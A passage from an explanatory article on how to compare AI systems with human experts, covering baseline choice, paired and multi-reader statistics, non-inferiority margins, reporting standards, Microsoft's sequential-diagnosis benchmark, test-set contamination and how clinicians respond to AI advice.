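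Whether to tell the radiologists the ratio beforehand depends on the claim being tested. If a hospital wants to know whether a program would do less harm than its radiologists do now, the radiologists should use their usual judgement, and the hospital can apply its own ratio to the results. If the radiologists do worse than the program, that would show that their decisions don't fit the hospital's priorities, which the hospital might be able to fix by telling them what those priorities are. If the claim is that the program is better at detecting tumours, the radiologists need to know the ratio beforehand, or they can state a probability for each case and the evaluator can apply the same threshold to their answers and the program's. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities under a proper scoring rule because the evaluator can later score them by another rule without misreading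 what people meant.

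## Which experts, how many cases, and how is the difference tested?

Ten radiologists who read the same scans will get different scores, and a system may well beat six and lose to four. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the test which experts the system must match, because each choice supports a different claim.

| The system beats | What this supports | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
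| The average expert | It does better than a typical member of this group | A few very weak members can drag the average down |
| The best expert | It does better than anyone in this group | Luck helps decide who comes out best |
| A panel that decides together | It could stand in for a case conference | Few patients get a panel, so a system that loses to one may still improve on their care |
| The people who would otherwise do the work | It would improve on the present service | These people may be easy to beat |

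A panel of experts is much harder to outperform than its individual members. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A system that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than each doctor but less accurate than the majority. Real doctors tend to make errors on the same cases, so real panels gain less than this. If the same doctors also supply the reference standard, the evaluator has to score each doctor against a reference that excludes that doctor's own answers.

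The most useful comparison for a decision-support product is usually with the people who would otherwise do the work. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023) compared eight commercial AI models with 204 radiologists from 11 countries. The AI had an overall AUC of 0.87, against 0.96 for the radiologists. But on mammograms it was non-inferior to the least experienced radiologists, meaning it was not worse than them by more than a set margin. A hospital that relies on trainees could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from these results to one that relies on specialists.

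AIs with almost identical scores can also be ahead of radiologists in one study and far behind them in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) lists 14 studies of AI, only three of which also give an AUC for the radiologists. In one from 2019, the AI scored 0.840 and the average of 101 radiologists was 0.814. In one from 2023, the AI scored 0.830 and the radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms scored 0.930. The 2023 design probably favoured the original readers somewhat, since their own decisions determined which women had further tests.

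### The better of two equals

Using the best expert as the baseline raises the bar even when nobody is better than anybody else. Suppose two equally skilled people each attempt a task, and their scores *X* and *Y* are independent and follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The higher score is

max(*X*, *Y*) = (*X* + *Y*)/2 + |*X* − *Y*|/2.

The first term averages *μ*. The difference *X* − *Y* is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of √2*σ*, and its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that. The second term therefore averages *σ*/√π, or about 0.56*σ*.

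| Equally skilled experts | Average of the best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If experts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of two will average 65.6 points and the best of ten 75.4. A system as good as these experts would seem to trail the top scorer by 5.6 or 15.4 points. When experts differ in skill, part of the top scorer's lead is genuine. An evaluator can find out how much by picking the best expert on half of the cases and scoring that person on the other half.

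The same arithmetic flatters a system when its developers try five versions on the test cases and report the best one.

### Three baselines from 2026

Three AI benchmarks from 2026 use different human baselines. *TasteVal* uses the best expert attempt on each task, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean across all its experts, and *FactoryBench* relies on one person.

| Benchmark | Experts | Baseline | Best result by a model |
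|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | 24 on 8 tasks, at least 2 per task | Best attempt on each task | 2.30 times as efficient as the baseline |
| ABC-Bench | 9 to 13 on each of 3 tasks | Means of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 | 0.96, 0.78 and 1.00, leaving out models that refused at least half of a task's items |
| FactoryBench | 1 on 60 items | 0.962 and 0.980 on the two easier levels | 0.712 and 0.662 |

TasteVal's tasks are open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. A model or a human expert designs the experiments, and the same coding assistant carries them out but is not told which of the two designed them. Each side has 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but the researchers paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

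The score is a ratio of computing time, so a model that needs 20 hours to match what the experts achieved in 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result is strong because the design favors the humans. Each model's score averages six runs per task, while the human score is the best attempt out of an average of three.

However, the interval comes from resampling the tasks and the models' runs while holding the experts' results fixed, so it doesn't account for chance in which 24 people signed up. That could matter a lot on a task that only two of them attempted. The experts also seem to have been learning the format as they went. An automatic monitor rejected about 6 of the 49 experiments in the average expert run, mostly because the description was too vague, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing.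 Rejections used no computing time, but a practice task might still have helped.

Even with equal computing time, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, most of it salary. For the cost of one expert run, someone could run the model about 30 times and keep the best result.

ABC-Bench tests whether AI agents can do laboratory biology that involves programming, such as designing DNA fragments or writing instructions for a pipetting robot. The human experts had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Liu and colleagues ran every model ten times and report that, excluding those that refused, all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks.

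The median expert scored close to zero on fragment design. Liu and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their figures. The model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, which put it at the 58th percentile of the 12 experts, so five of them did at least as well. Those five account for about 3.75 of the 4 points that all 12 experts scored, which leaves a quarter of a point for the other seven. The mean of 0.33 therefore doesn't represent any of the experts, who either solved most of the task or failed almost completely.

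Many of the failures may have had little to do with biology. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions, and point out that a specialist would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Their baseline can support the claim that models beat biologists who have to work in Python, but not that they beat biologists working as usual. Liu and colleagues also left refused items out of the scores, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on fragment design covers at most half of the items. Running a model ten times only reduces the random variation in that model's score, and doesn't make up for having few experts or few tasks.

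FactoryBench had one expert answer questions about sensor data from industrial robots, using any tool except a language model. The expert's scores of 0.962 and 0.980 are enough to show that the answers are in the data, but not that the models are worse than a typical robotics engineer, because this expert may be exceptional. The six models were also not the newest, so the gap between the models and the expert may have narrowed.

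On the third level, which covers what would have happened if a fault had occurred earlier, the expert scored only 0.625 and did not have the top score. FactoryBench attributes this to a lack of suitable tools rather than faulty questions. With only one expert, it is hard to rule out either faulty questions or a gap in that person's knowledge. If a second expert had independently given the same "wrong" answers, the error would more likely be in the answer key.

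### Two hundred cases in pairs

Once the experts are chosen, the evaluator has to test whether the difference between them and the system could be due to chance. Suppose the system and one expert answer the same 200 cases.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 130 | 30 |
| System wrong | 15 | 25 |

The system is right on 160 cases (80%) and the expert on 145 (72.5%). On 155 cases they were both right or both wrong, so these reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 45. If the two were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* cases that only the system got right and *c* that only the expert got right, the test statistic is

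(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 15)² / 45 = 5,

which gives p ≈ 0.025. Working out the coin tosses exactly gives about 0.04, and is the safer method when there are few disagreements.

Treating the scores as if they came from two separate groups of 200 cases would give p ≈ 0.08 from the same answers. An unpaired test allows for the chance that one side drew easier cases, which can't happen when both sides have the same ones. The 95% interval for the system's lead is 1 to 14 percentage points with pairing and about −1 to 16 without it.

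Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. Let *q* be the share of cases on which exactly one side is right, and *d* the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs about

*n* = 7.85*q*/*d*²

cases. With the figures above, *q* is 0.225 and *d* is 0.075, so *n* is about 310. With separate cases for each side, it would take about 500 each. Two hundred paired cases would miss a real difference of this size about four times in ten.

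When the answers are numbers, the evaluator can subtract the expert's error from the system's on each case and test whether the average difference is zero. In either kind of test, five scans of one patient are not independent, so the analysis has to group them.

### Pairs lost in a meta-analysis

*Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of AI programs that tell pancreatic cancer from an inflamed pancreas. In eight of them, clinicians judged the same patients as the AI. The AI's pooled sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, compared with 77% and 80% for the clinicians.

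Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons "lacked formal paired statistical testing" and advise caution. Their pooling also broke up the pairs. Because many studies had tried several algorithms, they combined 32 sets of results for AI and 14 for clinicians, and treated all the sets as independent. Counting the same patients repeatedly makes the intervals too narrow and can create a difference where none exists.

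Suppose AI and clinicians are equally accurate, both right on 90% of cases in an easy study and 70% in a hard one. The easy study reports results for nine algorithms and the hard one for only one, while each reports results for one group of clinicians. If every set of results counts equally, the AI averages 88% and the clinicians 80%. Subtracting the clinicians' score from the AI's within each study before combining the studies gives the correct difference of zero.

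The 11-point gap in sensitivity may well be partly real, but nobody can test it properly until the eight studies report how often the AI and the clinicians disagreed and who was right.

### Experts vary as well as cases

Even a perfect paired test against one expert shows only how the system compares with that expert. A hospital wants to know how the system compares with its own radiologists, most of whom were not in the study.

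*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) shows how a result can depend on one person. It tested a program that looks for a type of bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The program's specificity was 81.7%, against 77.1% for three radiologists together, a difference the study reports as highly significant (p < 0.001). Individually, the radiologists scored 55%, 87.2% and 89%, so two of the three did better than the program.

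The three radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 19 points. If we treat the three as a sample of radiologists in general, their average has a standard error of 19/√3 = 11 points, more than twice the program's lead of 4.6 points. The program's lead in sensitivity, 81.7% against 49.7%, is much harder to attribute to one weak reader.

Multi-reader multi-case analysis, in which a "reader" is an expert who judges cases, takes both sources of luck into account. With *R* readers who each judge the same *N* cases, the squared standard error of the system's lead over the average reader is roughly

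*σ*<sub>R</sub>²/*R* + *σ*<sub>C</sub>²/*N* + *σ*<sub>RC</sub>²/(*RN*).

Here *σ*<sub>R</sub> is how much readers differ in skill, *σ*<sub>C</sub> is how much the system's lead varies from case to case for all readers alike, and *σ*<sub>RC</sub> covers the remaining variation, such as a case that is unusually hard for one reader. Adding cases doesn't reduce the first term. If *σ*<sub>R</sub> is 6 points and there are four readers, the standard error can't fall below 3 points, however many cases they read.

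According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (2023), two methods are in common use, and both allow conclusions about readers and cases outside the study. One, by Obuchowski and Rockette, calculates an AUC for each reader and then runs an analysis of variance that accounts for easy cases raising all the readers' scores together. The other draws readers and cases at random from the study, with repeats, and recalculates the difference thousands of times to see how much it varies. This second method works badly with only three or four readers.

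A typical study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 cases without it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) cites a recommendation of at least four readers, and preferably more. That study used 17 readers and 500 cases. Nine of the readers were residents, because the researchers expected residents to differ from one another more than senior radiologists do.

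*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014) distinguishes fully crossed designs, in which every reader judges every case, from split-plot designs, in which each group of readers judges only some of the cases. With 20 readers and 500 cases, a fully crossed study would need 10,000 readings. Dividing the same readers and cases into four groups, each with 5 readers and 125 cases, would reduce that to 2,500.

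The evaluator should set the number of experts and cases in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter to patients. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (2018) recommends this as the ideal but accepts that researchers sometimes plan for a larger difference because they lack the resources for more experts or cases. Such a study may easily miss a smaller difference that still matters.

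### How much worse is acceptable?

A hospital may be satisfied with a system that is about as good as its experts if the system is faster or cheaper. A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence that the system is not unacceptably worse. The evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss in performance, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for its lead over the experts lies above minus that margin.

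*Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), a study of three-dimensional mammograms, tested whether an AI program alone was as good as the average radiologist, using a margin of 0.05 in AUC set beforehand. The researchers also fixed the order of their secondary tests in advance, so that they could not run many tests and report only the successful ones.

With a margin of 5 percentage points, four possible results would read as follows. The first is the interval from the 200 cases.

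| 95% interval for the system's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +14 | Better than the expert |
| −3 to +9 | Non-inferior |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, but also significantly worse |
| −12 to +8 | Inconclusive |

A system can be both worse than the experts and non-inferior to them if it is worse by an amount someone has declared acceptable. This may explain why the study of 204 radiologists found the radiologists superior to the AI on chest X-rays and also found the AI non-inferior to them.

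The evaluator should choose the margin based on the harm it permits. If 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, a 5-point margin in sensitivity allows three more missed cancers, and the evaluator should be able to explain what the women get in return. The margin also has to be smaller than the experts' advantage over a simpler method. If a simple checklist is right 70% of the time and experts 74%, a 5-point margin would allow a system no better than the checklist to pass.

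Such a test is easy to abuse. Someone can widen the margin after seeing the results, or choose weak experts. Developers can also compare each new version with the last one instead of with experts, so three versions in a row could each lose 4 points and pass. Careless errors in the reference answers also make it easier to show that a system is "no worse", and harder to prove that it is better, because they shrink the measured difference. If a share *e* of the reference answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong at random, every difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% wrong, a system that is really 6 points worse appears only 4.8 points worse.

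*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) describes an earlier study in which McKinney and colleagues chose different cut-offs for their AI depending on which group of readers they were comparing it with. Choosing them on separate training cases was legitimate, but a hospital can run a program at only one cut-off at a time, so it can't assume it will get both results.

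### What to report about the experts

Readers can check these choices only if the evaluators publish them. Kang and colleagues audited 101 image benchmarks and found that only 49 had a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what AI developers should report, with a minimum and a fuller version of each item. It covers chemical and biological tests, but its items on human baselines would suit almost any field.

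| Subject | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many there were, and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and anything that may have biased the sample |
| Their scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems during the test |
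| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Details that support the reason, and the main doubts about the substitute |

Liu and colleagues' account of ABC-Bench covers most of these items, so readers can see how unevenly the experts performed. The list doesn't include case-by-case results, so evaluators should also report the four counts from the paired table for each expert, since readers can't reconstruct them from the averages.

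Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the whole standard, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. All three reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

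The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six benchmarks. The model scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is much more important for judging its risks than its improvement over earlier models.

Reed and colleagues note that one of the borrowed baselines did not match the model's task. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. This probably gave the model a considerable advantage, because o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one.

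## When are fixed, shared inputs better than hidden or changing ones?

In the ultrasound example, the program and the sonographer each received one finished set of images and one record per mother. The hospital could have run the test in four other ways. It could have hidden the cases from the program's developers until the test, or started both the program and the sonographer on a single image and let them request more. It could have run the program several times on each pregnancy, changing the brightness of the images or the wording of the record. Or it could have used the program on the ward and followed what happened to mothers and babies.

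Test cases can be hidden from the developers and the inputs can still match, because the program and the sonographer can open the same file on the day of the test. The other three designs change the inputs. Someone who asks for different images gets a different file, and rewording a record changes the input. On a ward, the patients, staff and treatment all change during the test.

A fixed, shared file is the best choice when the claim is about judgement, meaning who gives the better answer from the same information. Any gap between the scores then comes from what each side did with the file, or from chance. The drawback is that someone else has already made some of the choices. With ultrasound, for example, a sonographer decided which images to take, so the test doesn't measure how well either side would have chosen them.

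### Microsoft's step-by-step test

Doctors usually have to make those choices themselves. *DxDirector*, a paper about a language model trained to handle the whole diagnostic process, points out that such models usually receive complete clinical information, while a real case often starts with one vague complaint. Dominic King, the head of Microsoft AI's health unit, makes the same point in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

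For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), King's team converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into four-step exercises that start without the summary and provide information on request.

1. The participant reads two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs.

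2. The participant asks questions or orders tests. A "gatekeeper", OpenAI's language model o4-mini, has the full case file and reveals only what the participant requests. It refuses vague requests, so a participant has to order a specific blood count instead of "blood work".

3. Software adds up the bill, with $300 for each visit and prices for tests from an American health system's 2023 list.

4. The participant commits to one diagnosis. Another OpenAI model, o3, compares it with the published one and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

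Microsoft's own entry was the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or DxO, which has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the costs, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

Participants often requested findings that the published case didn't mention. At first, the gatekeeper replied that these were not available, but participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent realistic results that fitted the rest of the case, without disclosing that it had done so. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some with real findings and some with invented ones. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

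Invented findings can still distort the evaluation in a way that such a review would probably miss. The gatekeeper knows the diagnosis and reports what a test would most likely have shown, whereas real tests sometimes come back normal in ill patients or turn up something irrelevant. If the invented results point to the diagnosis more clearly than real ones would, whoever orders the most unreported tests gains an advantage. Two participants who order the same unreported test could also receive different results, unless the evaluator saves the first result and reuses it.

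The grader counts a score of 4 or 5 as correct. A 4 means the participant named the core disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Adding an unrelated diagnosis to the right one lowers the score to 3, so participants can't hedge by naming several diagnoses.

It may seem worrying that o3 graded the answers, since the main version of DxO also ran on o3. But Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones, and disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112. In four of those five, they thought o3 had been too strict. A biased grader therefore can't explain much of the gap in these results from the preprint:

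| Participant | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, closed-book | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 without DxO | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI systems answered all 304 cases, while the physicians worked only on the newest 56, and each completed about 36 of those. Nori and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on all 304, so the mismatch probably understates the AI's lead. Comparing the physicians and the AI systems on the 56 shared cases would still be cleaner, for the same reason that the hurricane center scores all its forecasts on the same storms.

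The closed-book rule was a bigger problem. Nori and colleagues banned search engines because physicians could have found the answers to the published cases online. But a language model is trained on a vast amount of medical text, so the ban kept physicians from consulting references while the model could still draw on its training.

The version published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 added an open-book condition. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians identified the expected diagnosis in 22% of the complex cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, compared with 83% for DxO. The open-book figure is the fairer one. If any physicians came across a published case, their true score would be lower than 36%.

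*SDBench*, Microsoft's web page for the benchmark (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), states that the published results combine the validation and test cases, which made up the full 304 in the preprint. If the physicians in the *Science* study again answered only the newest cases, the 83% and the 36% come from different sets of cases, and the physicians' score would need to be compared with DxO's score on the cases they answered.

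All the complex cases came from a journal that chooses them because they are hard and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, and the test wouldn't have penalized a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone. For the *Science* paper, Microsoft added more ordinary cases from an emergency department. DxO scored 80% on these and physicians scored 47%, a lead of 33 points, compared with 47 points over the open-book physicians on the journal cases. The physicians were also generalists, who in practice would send many of the journal's patients to a specialist. These results are strong evidence that DxO beats a single generalist at this exercise, but they don't show how it compares with the specialists such patients would eventually see.

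### Asking well and inferring well

DxO's lead could come from asking better questions, from drawing better conclusions from the answers, or from knowing when to stop. The final score combines all three. Suppose a participant obtains the decisive finding in a share *q* of cases, and is right with probability *r*<sub>1</sub> when they have it and *r*<sub>0</sub> when they don't. The expected accuracy is

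*a* = *q* *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*) *r*<sub>0</sub>.

Very different participants can therefore end up with the same score, as in this invented example.

| | Obtains the finding | Right with it | Right without it | Score on request | Score with the full file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 90% | 60% | 10% | 55% | 60% |
| Participant B | 50% | 95% | 15% | 55% | 95% |

Participant A asks good questions but draws poor inferences from the answers, while participant B does the opposite. Giving both the full file sets *q* to 1 and reveals the difference. A hospital could then have A take histories and B interpret them, or train B to order better tests. It would have concluded from the two scores of 55% that they were interchangeable.

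One of Nori and colleagues' cases shows how much a single question can matter. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without DxO, the underlying model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. DxO's panel asked early on about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. If the model and DxO had both received a file that mentioned the sanitizer, they might well have scored the same.

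The physicians may also have stopped too soon. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In a hospital, a doctor would investigate a puzzling case for days. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, so part of their deficit may reflect the instructions rather than their ability. Low spending alone can't explain the deficit, though, because DxO with a budget spent less than they did and was right four times as often.

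To separate the skills, an evaluator could give physicians and DxO the full file for the same cases in a second round, using different physicians so that nobody sees a case twice. If DxO's lead shrank from 47 points to 10, most of the original lead would have come from gathering information. This works only if the full file favors neither side. A published case report tends to include the findings that turned out to matter and leave out dead ends, which helps both sides but may help one more.

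Swapping transcripts would be even more informative. The first round produces a transcript of what each side asked and learned. A second group of physicians could then diagnose from DxO's transcripts, with the diagnosis removed, and DxO could diagnose from the physicians' transcripts. This gives four scores, one for each combination of who asks the questions and who makes the diagnosis. If physicians reading DxO's transcripts did nearly as well as DxO, the best use of DxO might be to plan the tests and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

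Nori and colleagues argue that a fixed file can hide mistakes such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. A study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School supports this concern. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models tested were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider before reaching it. Testing the same models only on complete files would have shown mainly their accuracy at the final diagnosis.

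### Memorised cases and hidden test sets

A language model may have read a published case and its answer during training, so a high score may reflect memory rather than diagnosis. Developers can also tune a system to the test cases without meaning to, for example by keeping whichever prompt scores best on them.

Nori and colleagues guarded against both. They kept the newest 56 cases hidden from the development team and did not test any version of DxO on them until they had settled the design. Most of these cases were also published after the tested models' training cutoffs. DxO did about as well on the 56 cases as on the 248 older ones, and it still outperformed the same models used without it.

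This is reassuring, but 56 cases can't rule out a moderate effect. If accuracy is about 80%, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/56 + 0.8 × 0.2/248) = 0.059,

so the 95% interval extends almost 12 percentage points in either direction. The caption of one graph in the preprint also describes the newest cases as "provably outside the training corpora", although the text makes that claim for only the majority of them.

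Newer cases may simply be easier or harder than older ones, which could hide memorisation or create a false sign of it. The expert baseline helps here, provided that the experts answer both sets. Suppose the scores come out as follows:

| | Older, published cases | New, private cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 85% | 72% | 13 points |
| Experts | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The experts' drop suggests that the new cases are about 2 points harder. Without memorisation, the system should therefore have scored about 74% on the older cases, so the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the other 11 points of its 85% score. If *m* is the share of older cases it had memorised, and it always gets those right, then 0.85 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.74, which gives *m* = 0.42. This figure depends on strong assumptions, but the calculation shows that memorisation can affect a large share of the cases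 while raising the score by only 11 points.

Experts can remember cases too. A physician who reads the journal every week may recognise a case from last year, so evaluators should ask experts after each answer whether they had seen the case before.

Recent cases protect a test from contamination only until newer models are trained. The 56 newest cases in the preprint date from 2024 and 2025, so the training data of a 2026 model may include them. Testing such a model requires newer cases or private ones, such as hospital records that have never been released. Even private cases can leak once the evaluator sends them to a company's server, so the contract should forbid the company from storing them or using them for training.

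Secrecy makes it harder for readers to check the cases for ambiguous questions and wrong answers. One remedy is to publish a few examples and restrict access to the rest. Nori and colleagues publish five invented cases so that anyone can see how the benchmark works. The real cases require a licence from the journal, except for a set based on hospital records, which requires training and a signed data agreement. An evaluator who doesn't plan to reuse the cases can publish all of them after the test.

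An evaluator can still match the inputs when the cases are hidden, by giving the system and the experts the same complete file for each case, in the same form and on the same day. In Microsoft's test, the findings differed between participants only because Microsoft combined hidden cases with information given on request.

### Changing the case on purpose

Even a hidden file contains only one version of each case, so it can't show whether the system would have answered differently if a nurse had written the same note in a different order. To test this, an evaluator makes several versions of each case and runs the system on all of them.

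Suppose two systems are each right on 80% of cases. The first is always right on the same 80 of 100 cases and always wrong on the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of being right on any version of any case, depending on wording unrelated to the patient. If each case is tested in only one fixed version, both systems score about 80%. The next table shows their results on five versions of each case.

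| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one version | 80% | 80% |
| Right on all five versions | 80% | 33% |
| Majority of the five answers is right | 80% | 94% |

The 33% is 0.8⁵, and the 94% is the chance that at least three of five independent answers are right. A hospital could improve the second system by running it on several rewordings and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't help the first system, but the hospital may be able to find out which kinds of patients that system gets wrong and send them to a doctor.

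Some changes to the input should not affect the system's answer, such as a different order of findings, a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or an image from another brand of scanner. Other changes should affect it. For example, if a penicillin allergy is added to the record of a patient who needs an antibiotic, the system should not recommend penicillin. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a system that ignored the record altogether would pass a test that included only the first kind.

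Each altered case needs its own reference standard. Even a change that looks harmless, such as to a patient's age, sex or country, can make some diseases more likely. An expert who doesn't know the system's answers should confirm that the original reference answer is still correct, or write a new one.

The evaluator also has to separate the effect of the change from randomness in the model's answers. Many language models give different answers to the same text. If 6% of a model's answers differ between two runs on the same file, and 8% differ after someone rewords it, the rewording probably accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

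Experts are also inconsistent, and it is hard to say whether 8% is a lot without knowing how inconsistent they are. The 13 experts who measured the dogs' hearts read every image twice without seeing their earlier marks, so the network's consistency could be compared with theirs. This is harder with written cases, because a doctor who has just read about a patient will recognise the patient in a reworded note. The evaluator can instead assign the versions at random, so that each expert sees only one version of each case and some experts see each version.

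Varying the inputs makes it harder to compare the system with the experts unless both get the same versions. If the system reads tidy notes and the experts read garbled ones, a difference in their performance could come from the notes. The simplest solution is to use one fixed version for the main comparison and test the variations separately.

### Advice and the person who takes it

A gold-standard comparison can show that a system's advice is better than the expert's opinion, but the patient benefits only if the expert follows the advice when it is right.

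The 200 paired cases from the last section show what can go wrong. The expert was right on 145 of them, including 15 that the system got wrong, while the system was right on 30 that she got wrong. Suppose the expert now sees the system's answer before deciding. Let *f* be the share of the 30 cases in which she gives up her wrong answer for the system's right one, and *g* the share of the 15 in which she gives up her right answer for the system's wrong one. If the advice doesn't affect the other cases, the number she gets right changes by

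30*f* − 15*g*.

| How she uses the advice | *f* | *g* | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 145 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 160 |
| Follows it mostly when it is right | 80% | 20% | 166 |
| Follows it mostly when it is wrong | 20% | 60% | 142 |

The 30 and the 15 come from comparing the system with the expert, but *f* and *g* depend on her and on how the system presents its advice. With that advice, she could do better than either she or the system did alone, or worse than she did without it. In the GPT-4 study of 50 physicians, the results of those who could consult the model were closest to the first row. Their median score was only 2 points higher than the others', although the model alone scored far higher than either group.

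Wrong advice from an AI can worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the AI's suggestions for three of the cases. In one case, the AI diagnosed the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. The physicians given these errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was accurate throughout.

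All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, and all six cases counted equally, the loss was about 23 points on each of those three. The trial compared flawed advice with accurate advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. A second study that Bihorac describes, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, also measured how clinicians did without AI. It found that the accuracy of 457 American clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

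Both experiments gave wrong advice more often than a good product would, so they show how users react to errors but not how a typical product affects accuracy. An evaluator can combine such results with the system's real error rate. Planting errors is a sensible way to estimate *g*, because a study of a system that is right 95% of the time would otherwise have to be very large to include enough mistakes.

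Researchers can measure the effect of advice by comparing the human alone, the human with AI and the AI alone. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues developed a statistical framework for comparing all three and applied it to the bail hearings in Wisconsin. The risk score alone made more mistakes than the judge, but showing it to the judge had no significant effect on accuracy, which suggests that the judge was not following it blindly. Comparing only the judge alone with the score alone would have shown that the score was less accurate, but could not have predicted whether seeing it would make the judge less accurate too.

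Many studies save effort by testing the same people first without the AI and then with it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* did this with 42 orthopaedic physicians and 40 cases. The physicians diagnosed every case alone, then diagnosed the same cases again that day after seeing a language model's suggestions. They could not look anything up in between, so outside research can't explain an improvement. But people also correct some of their answers when they get a second look. The researchers could have measured this effect by having half of the physicians reconsider their answers without the model's suggestions.

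In the same study, the researchers first tried four language models on the 40 cases and chose one to compare with the physicians. If they chose the top scorer, some of its lead over the physicians would be luck, just as luck decides which of several equally good experts scores highest. Choosing the model using separate cases would have avoided this.

### Live use

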